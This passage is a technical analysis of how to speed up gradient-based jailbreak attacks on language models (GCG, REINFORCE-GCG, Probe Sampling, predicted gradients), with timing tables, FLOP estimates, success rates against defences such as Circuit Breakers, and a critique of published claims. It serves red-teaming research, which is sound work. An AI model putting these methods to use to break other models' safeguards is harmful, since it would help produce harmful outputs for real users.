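Speculative decoding can't speed up candidate scoring. The whole target text is given in advance, so the large model can score it in one pass without a draft. Speculative decoding therefore saves almost no time in an ordinary GCG run. At 1.3 seconds a step, 500 steps take about 11 minutes, and a 512-token reply at the end adds perhaps five seconds. Generating that reply 2.6 times as fast would shorten the run by less than half a percent.

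For other attacks, the benefit depends on the share of time they spend generating text. If that share is $g$ and generation becomes $s$ times as fast, the running time falls to

$$1-g+\frac{g}{s}$$

of what it was. For template attacks and Best-of-N, $g$ is close to 1 apart from the judge. PAIR can use a draft model for the attacker model as well as the target. Even its 30 parallel conversations are a small enough batch to get nearly the full speedup.

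Speculative decoding can speed up a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It doesn't help a classifier that answers yes or no, because the classifier generates only one token and spends almost all its compute processing the reply.

Speculative decoding can save a lot of time in attacks that test a reply at every step, for a small increase in FLOPs. When GCG uses 128 candidates and one 250-token reply per step, as in the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, generating the reply takes only 2% of the step's FLOPs, excluding the judge. On an H100 that scores candidates at half its peak speed, scoring and the gradient take about 0.37 seconds, while generating the reply without batching takes 1.05 seconds. Speculative decoding would cut the step from 1.42 seconds to 0.77 and add 1% to its FLOPs. The gain would be smaller if the program generated replies to many requests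 in one batch.

### The runtime of the REINFORCE attack

REINFORCE-GCG, described earlier, uses a judge's ratings of new replies to guide each step. The table breaks down the time for one step, in seconds, against Llama 3 on an H100 with 512 candidates, as reported in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*.

| Part of the step | Ordinary GCG | REINFORCE-GCG, short harmless replies | REINFORCE-GCG, long harmful replies |
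|---|---|---|---|
| Generating replies | none | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Judging replies | none | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Scoring candidates | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| **Total** | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13.2 |

(The paper describes the two REINFORCE totals as 2.2 and 11 times the time of ordinary GCG. Those ratios use the 1.2 seconds for scoring alone; with the full 1.3 seconds they are 2.0 and 10.2.)

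Generation takes only 26% of the longest step. Most of the time goes to scoring, because the attack scores every candidate against several replies of up to 128 tokens instead of one 26-token target text. Making generation 2.6 times as fast would therefore save only about two seconds out of 13.2, or 16%.

The saving would be larger when the model writes long but harmless replies. The attack then scores candidates on only the first 40 tokens of each reply, so a step takes about 6.4 seconds, about half of it spent on generation. Faster generation would cut the step time by roughly a third. This is likely early in a run, or against a model that keeps giving long refusals.

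The attack already saves time by compiling the generation code, stopping replies at 128 tokens and leaving the randomly sampled reply out of candidate scoring. The last of these cuts the total running time by almost 25%, about as much as instant generation would save in the longest step.

The PGD version of the attack depends more on generation speed than the GCG version because PGD scores very few texts per step. Generating and rating replies made an average step take 33.3 times as long with PGD, compared with 9.4 times as long with GCG. The experiments attacked 17 requests at once, which is probably still a small enough batch for speculative decoding to help.

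The new loss takes more time per step but achieves a higher success rate. On 200 HarmBench requests with 500 steps each, it raised GCG's ASR from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, and from 2% to 23% on a version of that model with the Circuit Breakers defence. A separate test on 50 requests ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps and plotted success against runtime. On Llama 3 8B, the REINFORCE attacks had a higher success rate at most time limits, so their advantage on that model does not come only from using more time.

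### A draft model for scoring candidates

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model to filter GCG's candidates. The main experiments use GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as the draft model for targets with 7 billion parameters. Each step starts with GCG's usual 512 candidates.

1. The draft model scores all 512, while the large model scores a random 32 of them, called the probe set.
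2. The program ranks the probe set by each model's losses and calculates how well the two rankings agree.
3. The large model scores the candidates that the draft model ranked best. The better the agreement, the fewer it scores.
4. The attack keeps the candidate with the lowest large-model loss, including those in the probe set.

To measure agreement, the program squares the difference between each candidate's two ranks and adds up the squares. If $D$ is that total and $k$ is the size of the probe set, the agreement score is

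$$\alpha = 1-\frac{3D}{k^3-k}$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the acceptance rate above.) Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give 0. Suppose the draft model ranks four candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 and the large model ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. Each candidate's two ranks differ by one, so $D = 4$ and $\alpha = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

For a batch of $B$ candidates, the large model then rescores $(1-\alpha)B/R$ of them, where $R$ is a fixed reduction factor, set to 8 in the main experiments. The agreement $\alpha$ with GPT-2 averaged 0.45, so the large model rescores about 35 of 512 candidates. Including the probe set, it scores at most 67 per step. Even if the two rankings were exact opposites, it would score no more than 96, so the method always relies heavily on the draft model.

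Filtering candidates with GPT-2 should reduce the FLOPs per GCG step about 6.5-fold when the target has 7 billion parameters. GPT-2's 512 scorings use as many FLOPs as about nine forward passes of the target, if both models split the text into equally many tokens. Adding the target's own 67 scorings and the equivalent of three forward passes for the gradient gives 79, compared with 515 for standard GCG. With a half-billion-parameter target, GPT-2's scorings would equal 127 of the target's forward passes, and the reduction would be only 2.6-fold.

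The next table shows results on 100 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, with each attack run for 500 steps on one A100. Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a worse suffix.

| Attack | ASR | Seconds per step | Trillion FLOPs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 9.2 | 202 |
| GCG with annealing | 68% | 2.7 | 51 |
| Probe Sampling | 81% | 2.6 | 41 |
| Probe Sampling with annealing | 74% | 1.6 | 32 |

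The paper's headline speedup of 5.6 times is for the last row relative to the first. Annealing alone makes GCG 3.4 times as fast, and Probe Sampling alone makes it 3.5 times as fast. On Vicuna, where GCG already succeeded on 99% of requests, Probe Sampling was 2.1 times as fast. Zhao and colleagues judged success by checking for refusal phrases, which can inflate ASR, so the comparison between attacks is more informative than the absolute rates.

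### Did filtering raise the success rate?

A 12-point rise in ASR from an approximation is surprising. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter adds useful randomness to a greedy search, but their tests on a separate set of 100 requests point to another explanation. The scoring counts in the next table are based on the average agreement of 0.45 and ignore overlap between the probe set and the filtered candidates.

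| Setting | Large-model scorings per step | ASR | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 66% | 9.16 |
| Probe Sampling, every candidate in the probe set | 512 | 87% | 9.58 |
| Probe Sampling, weak filter ($R=1$) | about 314 | 79% | 5.19 |
| Probe Sampling, main setting ($R=8$) | about 67 | 85% | 2.60 |
| Probe Sampling, strong filter ($R=64$) | about 36 | 60% | 2.01 |

When the probe set contains every candidate, the large model scores all of them and the attack keeps the best, as GCG does. The filter then has no effect, yet ASR was 21 points higher than GCG's. The gain must come from something else, such as a difference in the two programs or their random choices.

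The same table gives a better estimate of the speedup. Within the same program, going from the full probe set to the main setting cut the time per step by 73% and ASR by two points. Probe Sampling also made two versions of AutoDAN 2.3 and 2.5 times as fast, and their ASR changed by no more than 1.3 points. The evidence supports a large saving in time per step with little loss of success, but not the claim that filtering makes the attack stronger.

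It is less clear how much the draft model contributes, because the average agreement score of 0.45 can be read in two ways. Zhao and colleagues call the score Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, but their formula has a 3 where the usual one has a 6. Their formula therefore equals $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the usual coefficient. If they computed the score with that formula, 0.45 would mean a correlation of −0.1, so GPT-2 would rank candidates no better than chance. If their program computed the usual coefficient, as the paper's pseudocode suggests, 0.45 means moderate agreement.

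The score also did not predict which draft model worked best. Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama 2, had the lowest average agreement of seven draft models (0.35) and the highest ASR (91%). Flan-T5 had the highest agreement (0.61) and the lowest ASR (57%).

Comparing Probe Sampling with GCG limited to 67 random candidates per step would show what the draft model adds. Li and colleagues' results for GCG with 64 candidates suggest that much of Probe Sampling's saving may be available without a draft model.

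In *Claudini*'s random-token test at equal FLOPs, Probe Sampling ended with a mean loss of 4.10 and GCG with 4.43, a difference well within the spread between targets. A step that uses a fifth of the FLOPs lets an attack take five times as many steps, but here the extra steps lowered the loss only slightly.

*Claudini* left Probe Sampling out of its automatic tuning because that would have meant trying many draft models. In another experiment, the AI agent Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG's code and internet access, found Probe Sampling online, and chose Qwen2.5-0.5B as the draft model for its target, Qwen2.5-7B. Its best loss in that run was 2.12, compared with 6.03 for GPT-5.5, which mostly adjusted GCG's settings. The two agents differed in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate Probe Sampling's effect.

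### Predicting the gradient

The shortcut by Ciosek and colleagues, described earlier, replaces the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from each token's activations at one intermediate layer. In GCG, the predicted gradient only decides which swaps enter the shortlist. The model still computes the exact loss of every candidate, so a poor prediction leads to weaker candidates but not wrong losses.

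The table compares exact and predicted gradients in short GCG runs of 25 steps with a ten-token suffix.

| Target and test set | ASR, exact | ASR, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
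| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

None of the differences in ASR is clearly larger than chance would produce. A random suffix with no search succeeded on only 1% to 8% of requests to the first two models, so the predicted gradients, combined with exact scoring, produced working attacks. The study did not test GCG with random swaps and exact scoring, which would show whether the predicted gradients are better than none. In a similar test in the REINFORCE paper, random swaps did worse than swaps chosen by gradient. But random swaps scored with the REINFORCE loss still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so good scoring can make up for poorly chosen candidates.

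With 512 candidates, the gradient takes a larger share of a GCG step's time than of its FLOPs, probably because computing it involves only one text and leaves much of the GPU idle. But it took only 0.1 of 1.3 seconds in the REINFORCE timings, so removing it would save about 8% of the time, far less than the speedup in the table.

The published rates support the earlier suggestion that these runs scored far fewer candidates. On Qwen2.5-3B, they work out to about 0.25 seconds per step with exact gradients and 0.11 with predicted ones. At half its peak speed, an A100 could score only about 30 to 60 candidates of 50 to 100 tokens in 0.11 seconds. The result therefore applies to a GCG variant with a small batch of candidates, where the backward pass takes up about half of each step's time.

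Training the predictor also takes compute. For HarmBench, Ciosek and colleagues computed 16,640 exact gradients to fit it. They then tested it on 320 requests with 25 steps each, so it replaced 8,000 gradients, less than half the number used in training. The method saves compute only over a larger number of attacks, and the predictor needs retraining for each model and type of request.

Predicted gradients are less reliable when the attack has no exact scoring to correct them. In the single-step attack on embeddings described earlier, replacing exact gradients with predicted ones lowered ASR on Qwen2.5-3B from 22% to 4% on JailbreakBench requests. On the other two models, none of the embedding attacks with predicted gradients succeeded on those requests, while exact gradients gave ASRs of up to 30% and 26%.

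Gradient prediction might save a larger share of each step's time when combined with Probe Sampling. If filtering cut scoring from 1.2 seconds to about 0.2, a 0.1-second gradient computation would take up about a third of the step. But both shortcuts can change which suffix the attack keeps, so researchers would need to measure ASR for the combination.
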